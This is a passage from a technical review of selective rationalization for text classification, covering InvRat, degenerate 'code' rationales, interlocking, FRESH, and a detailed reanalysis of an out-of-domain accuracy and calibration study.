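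A bigger change does affect accuracy. To extend the example with an invented figure, suppose the overall verdict agrees with the smell label in only 30% of the test reviews. A classifier that learned to follow the verdict gets 30% right, which is worse than guessing. One that follows the palate remark gets 60%, because that remark copies the verdict half the time and the smell remark the other half. One that follows the smell remark still gets 90%. All three classifiers would have scored equally well on in-domain test data.

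### Using environments to find the stable clue

The two brands are environments in the sense of the earlier definition, and Chang and colleagues use the difference between them to choose a rationale. They keep the MMI goal and add a constraint:

Y ⊥ E | Z

Here E is the environment. The constraint requires that, once the rationale is known, knowing the environment doesn't help predict the label. Equivalently, H(Y|Z, E) = H(Y|Z). Extra information can never increase uncertainty, so the constraint is violated only when the left side is smaller than the right.

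A network can't compute these entropies directly, but the lowest cross-entropy of a classifier equals the entropy. The model, called InvRat, therefore has a selector g and two classifiers. One classifier, fᵢ, receives only the rationale, and its lowest loss is Lᵢ = H(Y|Z). The other, fₑ, receives the rationale and the environment label, and its lowest loss is Lₑ = H(Y|Z, E). The selector minimises

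Lᵢ + λ · h(Lᵢ − Lₑ)

where h is an increasing function, for instance h(t) = t, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the classifiers' own training included, this becomes a game:

min over g and fᵢ, max over fₑ: Lᵢ(g, fᵢ) + λ · h(Lᵢ(g, fᵢ) − Lₑ(g, fₑ))

The classifier with the environment label works against the selector, because any improvement in its predictions widens the gap that the selector is trained to narrow. If the selector keeps the overall verdict, this classifier can learn that a favourable verdict is slightly more reliable for one brand than for the other, and the selector is penalised. If it keeps the smell remark instead, knowing the brand does not improve the prediction, so the penalty is zero. After training, only the selector g and the classifier without the environment label, fᵢ, are used, so new texts need no environment label.

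In the worked example, the penalty would be tiny because, with equal numbers of reviews from the two brands, knowing the brand reduces the loss from predicting with the verdict by less than 0.002 bits, from about 0.47. On the combined reviews, the verdict predicts slightly better than the smell remark (a loss of 0.467 bits against 0.469), so with h(t) = t the objective favours the smell remark only if λ is about 1 or more. Training noise could easily hide such a small gap. In their own test with planted punctuation, Chang and colleagues used environments that differ far more, with the mark matching the label 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

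### The worst-case theorem

Chang and colleagues also prove a result about new environments. Suppose a classifier has learned the exact label frequencies for its rationale from the training data. An adversary then designs the test environment to make the classifier's loss as high as possible. The adversary may change how often smell remarks are favourable, how the verdict depends on the smell remark and the label, and how the palate remark depends on the other two. It may not change how the label depends on the smell remark. The theorem states that, among all subsets of the three remarks, the smell remark alone has the lowest worst-case loss:

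Z = X₁ solves min over Z, max over π₁, π₂, π₃ of L_test(Z; π₁, π₂, π₃)

X₁ is the smell remark, and π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the three distributions that the adversary controls.

To prove this, suppose the adversary makes the verdict and the palate remark unrelated to the label. Then only the smell remark contains any information about the label, and no classifier can have a loss below H(Y|X₁). The classifier that uses the smell remark alone has exactly this loss, because the link it learned still holds whatever the adversary does to the other two remarks. Every other subset is therefore at least as bad in its own worst case. In the example, the smell classifier has a loss of 0.47 bits in any environment the adversary can build. A classifier that follows the verdict with 90% confidence, and is now right half the time, has a loss of 1.74 bits, which is worse than the 1-bit loss from answering 50–50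 every time.

The theorem assumes unlimited training data, a sufficiently flexible classifier and training that reaches the global optimum. It also starts from three ready-made variables, whereas a real selector has to find the smell remark among a hundred or more words. It identifies the rationale that is best in the worst case but doesn't guarantee that InvRat will find it. For InvRat to find it, the training environments have to reveal that the other two remarks are unreliable.

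### When the assumptions fail

Someone must first divide the data into environments. Chang and colleagues suggest dividing beer reviews by brand, since some brands are better on appearance and others on palate. Many datasets have no such obvious division, and a poor one is useless. If two brands had the same number of favourable remarks about smell and were alike in every other way, selecting the overall verdict would satisfy the constraint perfectly but still fail in a later environment where the verdict no longer tracks the smell score.

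The rule that connects the reason to the label must also stay the same across environments. Suppose 90% of favourable smell remarks come with a good score in one environment, but only 70% do in another, where reviewers are stricter. Knowing the environment then helps to predict the label from the smell remark, so InvRat penalises the selector for keeping the right words. This could easily happen across review sites, where people can write the same sentence but give a different number of stars.

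Even with good environments and a stable rule, removing the non-causal clues can make predictions worse. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study outcomes with a cause the model cannot observe. In their main example, the outcome is Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, but the model is given only C₂ and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise. C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X doesn't cause Y, but it contains information about the missing C₁.

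Whether adding the non-causal variable X improves predictions depends on the kind of shift. A model fitted to unshifted data has an average squared error of 2 with C₂ alone and 1.5 with X added. If the mean of C₁ then shifts by 2, the errors are 6 without X and 2.5 with it, so X becomes even more useful. If extra noise with a variance of 4 affects X instead, the errors are 2 without it and 2.5 with it. Zuo and Wang also show that when the mean of C₁ differs between the training environments, no set of observed variables satisfies the invariance constraint, not even the genuine cause C₂. A method that requires invariance then can't use any of these variables, so it predicts the average.

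Their theory covers linear models and their applications use tabular data, so neither shows how often this happens in text. It could happen when a reviewer scores the smell without writing about it, because the remark about palate is then the best evidence in the review for the smell score. The minimax theorem still holds in its own setting, but its guarantee is for the worst shift, and many real shifts are milder.

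### Codes made of full stops and commas

InvRat addresses correlations in the training data, but a selector can also create correlations that the data don't contain. Suppose every review has at least one comma and one full stop, so that the presence of either is unrelated to the label. A selector that has read the whole review and judges it correctly 95% of the time could keep a full stop when it judges the review positive and a comma when it judges it negative. In the rationales that the classifier receives, a full stop then goes with a positive label 95% of the time. The mark alone provides 0.71 bits of information about the label, more than the smell remark did in the example above. This one-token rationale is therefore excellent by the MMI criterion.

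In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this degeneration and point out that it can happen in any jointly trained model whose selector can guess the label. It happened in their own experiments after they gave the selector a predicted label as an extra input, hoping to help it find the right words. From a review that compared a beer's appearance to swamp water, this selector kept only ". looks", "no" and "no".

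Their remedy is a third network, the complement classifier, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector pays a penalty of

max(L_rationale − L_rest + h, 0)

so it must make the loss on the remaining words, L_rest, exceed the loss on the rationale by at least a margin h. With a punctuation code, the remaining text still contains all the praise and complaints, the complement classifier does well, and the penalty is high. On the swamp-water review, the selector trained this way kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale is a global optimum of the combined objective if it is sufficient, is short enough and leaves too little information behind.

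That guarantee doesn't rule out codes. Zheng and colleagues note that a selector can keep all the real evidence and add a code, and the classifier can then use only the code. The rationale would look more reasonable, which makes the problem harder to notice.

The complement classifier also works against invariance. In the beer example, if the selector keeps only the smell remark, the complement classifier can still get 90% right from the overall verdict, so training pushes the selector to take the verdict and the palate remark as well. Chang and colleagues left this model out of their planted-punctuation test because it would be bound to select the planted marks. Adding a complement classifier to prevent codes may therefore make the model rely more on spurious correlations.

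A model whose selector passes the label to the predictor in code may not lose accuracy on new text. The selector encodes its own prediction for each text, so a full stop still means "positive" in a restaurant review, and the model is right whenever the selector's prediction is right. A fully degenerate model could therefore generalise as well as a full-text model, even though its rationales explain nothing.

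### Getting stuck on a poor rationale

Joint training can also fail without any code between the selector and classifier. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such failure, called interlocking. Suppose the label is about smell, but early in training the selector mostly keeps remarks about colour. The classifier learns to use these and gets 80% right, for a loss of 0.72 bits. With smell remarks it could learn to get 95% right, for a loss of 0.29 bits, but it has hardly seen any. When the selector tries one, the classifier therefore predicts close to 50–50, and the loss is about 1 bit. Because this is higher than the loss with colour remarks, training pushes the selector back to colour.

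Yu and colleagues trace this to the shape of the training objective. For a fixed classifier, the expected loss is an average over the possible rationales, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. Each possible classifier therefore gives a straight line, and a classifier that always adapts fully to the selector follows the lowest line at each point, which produces a concave curve. The curve's low points are at its ends, where the selector always makes the same choice. There may be several such ends with very different losses, and gradient descent can settle at a poor one.

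Their remedy, A2R, adds a second classifier that reads the whole text with each word weighted by its probability of selection. This classifier gets some information about words that the selector rarely keeps, and its convex objective offsets the concavity. According to *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022), A2R can't guarantee that interlocking never happens, and the weight of the offsetting term needs tuning. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, avoid joint gradient training by training the selector and the classifier separately with a genetic search, which varies and recombines many candidate solutions. They report better results than several earlier models on one synthetic and one real benchmark.

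### Spurious correlations from clean data

Liu and colleagues offer a more general explanation of codes. Let T be a trivial pattern, such as a full stop, that is independent of the label in the dataset, so P(Y|T) = P(Y). The classifier learns only from pairs of rationales and labels produced by a particular selector g, so it estimates P(Y|Z, g), and T may not be independent of the label in those pairs. If the selector happens to keep full stops a little more often in positive reviews, the full stop becomes a weak sign of a positive label. The classifier learns this correlation, and its gradient then pushes the selector to strengthen it.

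Methods such as InvRat can't find this correlation by examining the data, because the data doesn't contain it. To illustrate this, Liu and colleagues used the version of the beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had removed the strong correlations between ratings.

Their evidence includes an experiment with arbitrary snippets, which gave the same result for all three aspects of beer they tested. But the selector in that experiment had only a target length and no accuracy goal, so training did not push it to signal anything. The experiment shows how readily a classifier fits accidental patterns, which is how the feedback loop would start, but it does not show the loop itself.

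Their remedy is also a test. They add an attacker, a network that selects words from a review so that the classifier gives the wrong label. If the classifier has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. If the classifier relies on real praise, the attacker has trouble finding any there. For two classes, training alternates between two steps:

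- The attacker minimises CE(1 − Y, f(Z_A)), where CE is the cross-entropy, f the classifier and Z_A the attacker's selection.
- The selector and classifier minimise the usual CE(Y, f(Z)), and the classifier also minimises CE([0.5, 0.5], f(Z_A)), which trains it to answer 50–50 on the attacker's selection.

An obvious worry is that many negative reviews do contain real praise. The attacker will find it, and the classifier will then learn to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues answer this with a calculation. Suppose a phrase of praise occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and a share P₂ of negative ones, and the selector keeps it only in the positive reviews while the attacker picks it from the negative ones. The classifier's probability of "positive" for this phrase then settles at

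1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

This is 1 if the phrase never occurs in negative reviews and 0.75 if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so the classifier still gives the right answer.

The same formula also works for a full stop, though. Every review has one, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1, and the classifier would still answer "positive" with a probability of 0.75. The remedy therefore still allows codes, but it rewards them less than praise that is rare in negative reviews, so the selector has an incentive to switch.

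Liu and colleagues judged the results mainly by how well the rationales overlap with human markings, because their argument implies that accuracy can be high even with trivial rationales. The table gives this overlap as an F1 score out of 100 for recurrent networks that keep about 10% of the words. The last column is for their Llama comparison model, which they fine-tuned on the labels without fixing the length of its rationales.

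| Label | Standard two-step model | With attacker | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| Beer: aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 59.8 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 50.4 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 39.9 |

Adding the attacker also improved scores at the two other rationale lengths tested on the beer reviews. Over all twelve comparisons with the standard model, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 13.6 points. Over a stronger model, in which the selector and classifier share an encoder, it ranged from 0.2 to 6.9 points. With BERT in place of the recurrent networks, the attacker raised the score for beer appearance from 26.4 to 33.6, still far below the recurrent networks' score.

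The gains are consistent, but all the text experiments used a single random seed. Guerreiro and Martins found that rationales vary considerably between seeds, so each of the smaller gains is weak evidence on its own. The test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, so we still don't know whether the remedy helps on out-of-domain text.

The attacks are more direct evidence about codes. The attacker often flipped the standard model's predictions, but when the classifier had trained against it, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about what random answers would give. The high success rate against the standard model shows that its classifier had not learned to respond only to the evidence for its own label. It doesn't prove that the classifier relied on punctuation, since the attacker could also pick a real complaint about the taste from a review with a good score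 for smell.

### Does training in stages solve the problem?

FRESH seems to avoid these problems because its staged training rules out both interlocking and the feedback loop that Liu and colleagues describe. So if the last classifier fits an accidental pattern in the rationales, the mistake should show up as poor accuracy on held-out text.

Staged training still allows a hidden decision. The word-counting example of Zheng and colleagues is trained in stages, since the selection rule is fixed before the final classifier starts training. In another version they give, which is much harder to spot, the selector keeps the three most positive words if the hidden prediction is positive and the three most negative words otherwise. For the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving", the final classifier gets only praise or mostly complaint, depending on what the full-text model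 has already predicted.

FRESH can come close to this. Some attribution methods, such as input times gradient, score words by their effect on the predicted class. If the first model classifies a mixed review as positive, the praise may get the highest scores and the complaint may be left out of the rationale. The final classifier then repeats the first model's prediction, and the rationale doesn't show how the first model weighed the praise against the complaint. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. Attention weights aren't tied to a class, so the risk probably depends on the attribution method.

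Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for codes in FRESH, using the earlier test in which a separate network guesses a model's decision from only the positions of the kept words. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses. The gaps are cases where they could not get the training to work.

| Dataset | Chance | REINFORCE model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
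| IMDB, film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec, product reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AGNews, four news topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference, medical abstracts | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News, twenty newsgroup topics | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

The positions of the words FRESH selects partly predict its decisions on all six datasets. They are less predictive than the jointly trained models' positions on four datasets, as expected without the feedback loop, but more predictive on the other two. In a related test, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the decisions from the rationale's length and its numbers of punctuation marks and capital letters. For FRESH, this worked one to four points better than using the same counts from the full text.

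These effects are small, and a code is not the only possible explanation. The chance level assumes that a model predicts all labels equally often, so a model that predicts "positive" 54% of the time would produce the IMDB result even if the positions carried no information. Selecting relevant words can also make their positions predictive of the label, for instance if happy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end. The evidence doesn't show that FRESH uses a code, only that separate training is not enough to rule one out.

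So "faithful by construction" accurately describes what the last classifier received, but it doesn't mean that the rationale explains the whole model's decision. The critics disagree about what to do next. Zheng and colleagues want selectors that people can understand, and they found that current ones are far from it. They showed graduate students with machine-learning experience ten real decisions of a rationale model, then asked them to match rationales to sentences before and after a one-word change. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, when guessing would give about 40. This may be partly because, with HardKuma, over 70% of the changes in selection occurred at words other than the replaced one. Neither model in the study was FRESH, but FRESH's selections come from a full-text network that is no easier to understand.

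Jacovi and Goldberg propose replacing select-then-predict with predict-select-verify. A full-text model makes the decision, a selector then looks for words that support it, and the same model has to reach the same decision from those words alone. They also train the model on randomly masked texts so that it can handle fragments. The rationale is then only evidence for a decision the model has already made, and the selector can't influence that decision through the words it picks. However, any word in the text may have influenced the prediction. On a new dataset, such a model is exactly as accurate as the full-text model inside it, so it loses any protection that a selector might have given against irrelevant text.

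## Accuracy when the test set comes from another dataset

The main evidence on how much accuracy rationale models lose on new datasets is a 2022 study by Chrysostomou and Aletras. As they expected, accuracy fell, but in many cases the rationale models did about as well as full-text models on the same new text. The researchers concluded that HardKuma works out-of-domain "without significant sacrifices in predictive performance", and that much the same is true of FRESH, provided it uses a good attribution method. Their results support this for some pairs of datasets and contradict it for others.

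### Twelve transfers between six datasets

The six datasets form two groups of three. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other two in its group, which makes twelve out-of-domain pairs.

| Dataset | Texts | Training texts | Average words | Positive share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentences from film reviews | 6,920 | 17 | 50% |
| IMDB | whole film reviews | 20,000 | 241 | 49% |
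| Yelp | restaurant reviews | 476,000 | 154 | 50% |
| Music | Amazon reviews of digital music | 122,552 | 38 | 94% |
| Pantry | Amazon reviews of pantry goods | 99,423 | 24 | 88% |
| Instruments | Amazon reviews of musical instruments | 167,145 | 66 | 87% |

The Amazon reviews have a third label, neutral. Macro-F1 weights each label equally, so the Amazon scores depend mostly on the rare negative and neutral reviews. This helps explain why even full-text BERT scores only 70 to 72 on these datasets in-domain.

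Chrysostomou and Aletras chose the datasets so that some shifts would be smaller than others. SST and IMDB are both about films, and two of the Amazon categories are about music. But closeness of topic did not reliably predict accuracy. On IMDB, full-text BERT scored 88.6 after training on Yelp and 84.3 after training on SST. Yelp has nearly 70 times as many training texts as SST, and its texts are whole reviews. On instrument reviews, training on pantry goods gave 64.5 and training on digital music gave 61.2.

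The study used bi-LSTMs for HardKuma and BERT for FRESH, and it compared each with a full-text model of the same type. All scores are averages over five random seeds. Averaged again over the datasets, with scaled attention as FRESH's attribution method, they are:

| Model | In-domain (6 datasets) | Out-of-domain (12 pairs) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text bi-LSTM | 78.0 | 63.0 | 15.0 |
| HardKuma | 75.4 | 60.8 | 14.6 |
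| Full-text BERT | 81.7 | 75.3 | 6.4 |
| FRESH, scaled attention | 78.8 | 69.9 | 8.9 |

Most of the out-of-domain difference between HardKuma and FRESH comes from their networks. With full text, BERT scores about 12 points higher than a bi-LSTM on new datasets. Selecting a rationale lowers the out-of-domain score by 2.2 points with HardKuma and 5.4 with FRESH, compared with 2.6 and 2.9 in-domain. HardKuma's loss is therefore about the same on new datasets, while FRESH's nearly doubles. These figures are averages, and results vary widely between individual pairs of training and test datasets.

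### HardKuma against a full-text bi-LSTM

The table gives macro-F1 with the standard deviation over the five runs in brackets. Bold marks the HardKuma scores that did not differ significantly from the full-text score.

| Trained on → tested on | Full text | HardKuma | Gap | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 71.9 (0.9) | **65.7** (15.1) | 6.2 | 39.5% |
| SST → Yelp | 68.7 (3.2) | **67.7** (11.6) | 1.0 | 32.7% |
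| IMDB → SST | 77.5 (2.0) | 73.6 (2.2) | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 (5.3) | **47.2** (5.8) | −6.2 | 3.1% |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 (0.8) | 72.4 (0.8) | 8.0 | 14.1% |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 (1.0) | 73.3 (3.5) | 11.2 | 4.7% |
| Music → Instruments | 54.2 (1.1) | **53.3** (1.2) | 0.9 | 25.8% |
| Music → Pantry | 55.3 (0.4) | **54.7** (1.4) | 0.6 | 27.8% |
| Pantry → Music | 50.9 (1.9) | **51.0** (0.6) | −0.1 | 11.2% |
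| Pantry → Instruments | 55.9 (2.2) | **57.4** (1.2) | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Instruments → Music | 54.3 (1.4) | **53.7** (1.2) | 0.6 | 13.9% |
| Instruments → Pantry | 61.1 (1.5) | **59.5** (1.4) | 1.6 | 24.4% |

The claim of comparable performance is based on the nine of twelve scores in bold. All six Amazon gaps are under two points, and on two of those pairs HardKuma scored slightly higher than the full-text model. The gaps in the other group vary much more, from −6.2 to 11.2.

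Chrysostomou and Aletras noticed that in some cases HardKuma kept a different share of the words on new text but a similar number of them. After training on Yelp, the model kept about 12 words per review on IMDB, nearly the same number as on Yelp. After training on IMDB, it kept about five words per review on both datasets. By contrast, the models trained on SST kept about ten words per sentence on SST and nearly 100 per review on IMDB. The share of words they kept also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points on SST and 34 on IMDB.

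### FRESH against full-text BERT

With FRESH, the result depends on the attribution method used to choose the words. The next table shows the two best methods, again with bold for scores that the study marks as not significantly different from the full-text score. The last column gives the approximate length of the rationales that the final classifier received in training and at test time. The lengths differ because the researchers set the share of words by the test dataset: 20% for SST and the Amazon reviews, 10% for Yelp and 2% for IMDB.

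| Trained on → tested on | Full text | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Words in rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 64.0 | 3 → 5 |
| SST → Yelp | 87.9 | **88.1** | 75.4 | 3 → 15 |
| IMDB → SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 70.1 | 5 → 3 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 79.4 | 5 → 15 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 15 → 3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 66.6 | 15 → 5 |
| Music → Instruments | 61.2 | **58.0** | **57.4** | 8 → 13 |
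| Music → Pantry | 64.6 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 8 → 5 |
| Pantry → Music | 59.5 | **57.7** | 56.2 | 5 → 8 |
| Pantry → Instruments | 64.5 | **63.8** | **63.6** | 5 → 13 |
| Instruments → Music | 61.3 | **60.0** | 57.8 | 13 → 8 |
| Instruments → Pantry | 68.2 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 13 → 5 |

Scaled attention has a bold score for five of the twelve pairs, and DeepLift for two of those five. The two methods trail the full text by similar amounts in-domain (2.9 and 3.8 points on average) and are also close on the Amazon transfers. But on the film and Yelp transfers, DeepLift trails the full text by 17 points on average and scaled attention by only 8. The methods are less than a point apart on in-domain IMDB reviews, so comparing them there would not have revealed this difference.

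The other methods do even worse. Plain attention scores 8 points below the full text in-domain and 13 points below it out-of-domain. Input times gradient is 22 to 23 points below in both cases, so it loses nothing extra on new datasets but already does poorly in-domain. After training on IMDB, its score rises on new datasets, from 59.8 to about 69 or 70. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute this to length, because the classifier receives 10% or 20% of the text on the other datasets but only 2% of an IMDB review, which is too little for a method that ranks words badly.

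The study includes no FRESH model trained on randomly chosen words. This baseline would show how much of each score comes from choosing the right words and how much a model could achieve with any few words from a review.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained FRESH on continuous spans of the same length. Spans are easier to read, but with scaled attention they did 2.5 points worse than individually selected words in-domain and 1.4 points worse out-of-domain. With input times gradient, spans did better than individual words in 17 of the 18 combinations of training and test data.

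The researchers report the same improvement for integrated gradients, but those numbers look wrong. In the table for spans, all 18 integrated-gradients scores repeat another method's score from the same row, down to the standard deviation. Five of the method's 18 scores for individually selected words do too. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce so many exact matches, and the most likely cause is a copying error. The paper's example of integrated gradients rising from 59.7 to 82.5 on IMDB uses one of the repeated scores, DeepLift's result for spans. Unless the scores are checked against the original outputs, the study is poor evidence about integrated gradients on new datasets.

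FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLift beats HardKuma in most cases, though the paper claims it does in every case. HardKuma scored higher than both versions of FRESH when trained on Yelp and tested on SST (72.4), and on in-domain music reviews (66.8, against 66.1 for the better FRESH version).

### Does "not significantly different" mean comparable?

A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the variation between runs. If the runs vary a lot, even a big difference may not be significant. On in-domain music reviews, HardKuma is 0.8 points behind the full-text model, which is significant because every run gave nearly the same score. When trained on SST and tested on IMDB, it is 6.2 points behind, but the difference is not significant.

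Selecting words hurts HardKuma about as much on new text as on familiar text, with average gaps of 2.2 and 2.6 points respectively. Only three of the twelve gaps on new text are significant, compared with five of the six on familiar text, mainly because the results on new text are noisier.

The most variable result is HardKuma's when it is trained on SST and tested on IMDB, with a standard deviation of 15.1 across five runs. Four runs at 72.5 and one at 38.7 would produce the published mean and standard deviation, though other combinations would too. If the scores were split this way, HardKuma would usually match the full-text model but occasionally fail completely, which is a serious risk for anyone who can train only one model. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 13 points in HardKuma's favour to 25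 points against it, so five runs are too few to show which model is more accurate here.

The transfer from IMDB to Yelp counts as a success because the full-text bi-LSTM also did badly, scoring 41.0 to HardKuma's 47.2. Both scores are worse than random guessing, which would get about 50 because Yelp's test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. A model that gave every review the same label would get 33. The two models are comparable, but neither is usable. The shift isn't that hard, since full-text BERT scored 91.0 on it. Without this pair, HardKuma's average out-of-domain gap rises from 2.2 to 2.9 points.

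The Amazon results are much better evidence for the claim. Intervals of the same kind rule out a loss of more than four points on each of the six pairs, and of more than three on most of them. To show that two models perform equally well, a researcher should decide in advance how big a loss would matter and then check that the whole interval stays below it. With a limit of four points, HardKuma would pass this test on the Amazon reviews, but on the film and Yelp reviews it would fail or the data would be too noisy to tell.

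A standard t-test calculated from the published means and deviations, assuming five independent runs per model, reproduces every significance mark in the HardKuma table. For FRESH, however, it finds a significant difference in three of the five scaled-attention scores that the paper marks as not significantly different from full-text BERT. For example, when the models were trained on pantry reviews and tested on music reviews, full-text BERT scored 59.5 with a deviation of 0.7 and FRESH scored 57.7 with a deviation of 0.6, a small but clearly significant difference under this test. The other two scores, for SST to Yelp and pantry to instruments, remain non-significant. Chrysostomou and Aletras may have used a different version of the test or fewer runs for some models, but this doesn't affect the score gaps themselves.

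FRESH with scaled attention scores higher than HardKuma on eleven of the twelve pairs of training and test datasets. HardKuma looks more robust if we count significant differences, because it does not differ significantly from its full-text model on nine pairs, compared with five for FRESH. This is partly because HardKuma's full-text model is a bi-LSTM, which is easier to match on new text, and partly because HardKuma's own results vary more.

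### Why do models trained on Yelp transfer badly?

Two of the twelve pairs of training and test datasets account for much of FRESH's out-of-domain loss. With scaled attention, the models trained on Yelp score 27.5 points below the full-text model on SST and 10.6 points below it on IMDB. The average gap over the other ten pairs is 2.7 points, slightly smaller than the in-domain gap. HardKuma also has its two largest gaps when trained on Yelp.

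Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that the large Yelp training set leads HardKuma to learn more domain-specific information. The data alone can't be the cause, because full-text models trained on the same reviews transfer very well. The bi-LSTM trained on Yelp scored 84.5 on IMDB, compared with 71.9 for the one trained on SST. On SST it scored 80.4, compared with 77.5 for the one trained on IMDB. A network can therefore learn to recognise praise and complaints about films from Yelp reviews, but something about selecting words interferes with this.

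For FRESH, the length of the rationale is an obvious suspect. The final classifier learned from about 15 words per Yelp review. On SST it received only three or four words, and on IMDB about five. Among the film and Yelp pairs, the gap to the full text grows almost steadily as test rationales get shorter relative to those in training:

| Trained on → tested on | Test length ÷ training length | Gap with scaled attention |
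|---|---|---|
| SST → Yelp | 4.5 | −0.2 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| SST → IMDB | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| IMDB → SST | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| Yelp → SST | 0.2 | 27.5 |

A classifier trained on three words per text seems to cope well with 15, which is plausible because extra words usually add evidence. One trained on 15 has to decide with less evidence when it gets only three.

Rationale length alone doesn't explain several results, however. From instruments to pantry goods, the rationales shrink from 13 words to five, about as sharply as from Yelp to IMDB, but the gap is only 3.7 points. On SST, the other four attribution methods gave the Yelp-trained classifier as many words as scaled attention did, and all scored higher, between 67 and 70. Scaled attention has by far the best average of the five methods, so it must have picked especially unhelpful words here. Using continuous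 spans raised its score from 59.3 to 65.5, which suggests that this classifier does better with three neighbouring words than with three scattered ones.

HardKuma's results also suggest that the loss of accuracy comes from which words the model selects rather than how many. When trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, it kept 12 words per review, about as many as on Yelp, but scored 11.2 points below a model that read the full text. A HardKuma model trained on IMDB scored 82.0 there with only five words per review, so 12 words should have been enough.

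Both causes may be at work. Two tests that the study doesn't include could separate them. One would give the Yelp-trained FRESH classifier longer rationales from SST, perhaps 10 of the 17 words. The other would give it the words that an SST-trained selector picks, so that only the selector changes. The study used the test dataset's usual rationale length, which made FRESH easier to compare with HardKuma but meant that the length and the dataset always changed together. Choosing the length is a wider problem for FRESH. In the doctoral thesis *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Chrysostomou calls it an open problem and proposes setting the length separately for each text.

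### Confidence on new datasets

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this, with zero being perfect. It is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size.

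The paper's main text compares only macro-F1, but its appendix also gives calibration errors, which are less favourable to selection. With scaled attention, FRESH has a higher error than full-text BERT in all 18 combinations of training and test data. The average error in-domain is 5.6 points for FRESH and 3.6 for full-text BERT, and out-of-domain it is 10.6 for FRESH and 5.0 for full-text BERT. Even when the models are trained on SST and tested on Yelp, where FRESH has the higher macro-F1, its calibration error is 8.1, compared with 4.2 for full-text BERT.

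The worst case is again Yelp to SST, with a calibration error of 33.5. FRESH's macro-F1 of 59.3 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 60 to 65% on a balanced test set. With two labels, a model's confidence in its chosen label is always at least 50%, so underconfidence can't explain such a large error. The classifier must have been highly confident overall while mislabelling more than a third of the sentences.

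HardKuma shows a similar pattern. Excluding IMDB to Yelp, where the full-text bi-LSTM has an error of 39.4, HardKuma's out-of-domain error averages 6.5, compared with 3.2 for the full-text model. One possible reason is that a selector tends to remove words that would have lowered the classifier's confidence. If it keeps "superb" and drops "drags", the classifier's input is clearly positive.

People often use a model's confidence to decide which predictions to check by hand. If a rationale model is as accurate as a full-text model on new text but more often confidently wrong, it is harder to supervise. The rationale may help a reviewer catch such errors, but the study did not test that.

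### Does it help if models rank words alike?

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried to explain why some attribution methods transfer better. They scored the words in texts from one dataset with two models, one trained on that dataset and one trained on another. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if both models rank the words in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They expected similar rankings to go with good accuracy on new datasets.

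Attribution methods with more strongly correlated rankings generally had worse FRESH scores. Integrated gradients and input times gradient had strong correlations and the worst scores, and plain attention was in between on both. DeepLift and scaled attention had the best scores, though DeepLift's correlations were near zero and scaled attention's ranged from low to strong. The paper concludes that low correlation indicates less attachment to spurious correlations from training.

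A near-zero correlation between two models' word rankings doesn't show that a method protects against spurious correlations. The random baseline's correlation is also near zero, and choosing random words offers no such protection. A method that ranked words by their number of letters would give a perfect correlation between any two models, but its rankings would contain no information about either model. Correlation measures whether two rankings agree, not whether the reasons they agree or disagree are good. All these models also started from the same pre-trained BERT, so a method that mostly reflects what they still have in common would give similar rankings whatever the training reviews were about.

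A simpler explanation is that the two methods with strong correlations probably pick poor words everywhere, since they also have the worst in-domain scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras write in the paper's appendix that weak in-domain performance holds these methods back.

A fairer test holds the attribution method fixed and compares different training sets. The appendix allows this because it reports the overlap between the words a model selects and those selected by a model trained on the test dataset itself. The table gives this overlap as a percentage, using scaled attention and the rationale length that FRESH used on each test set.

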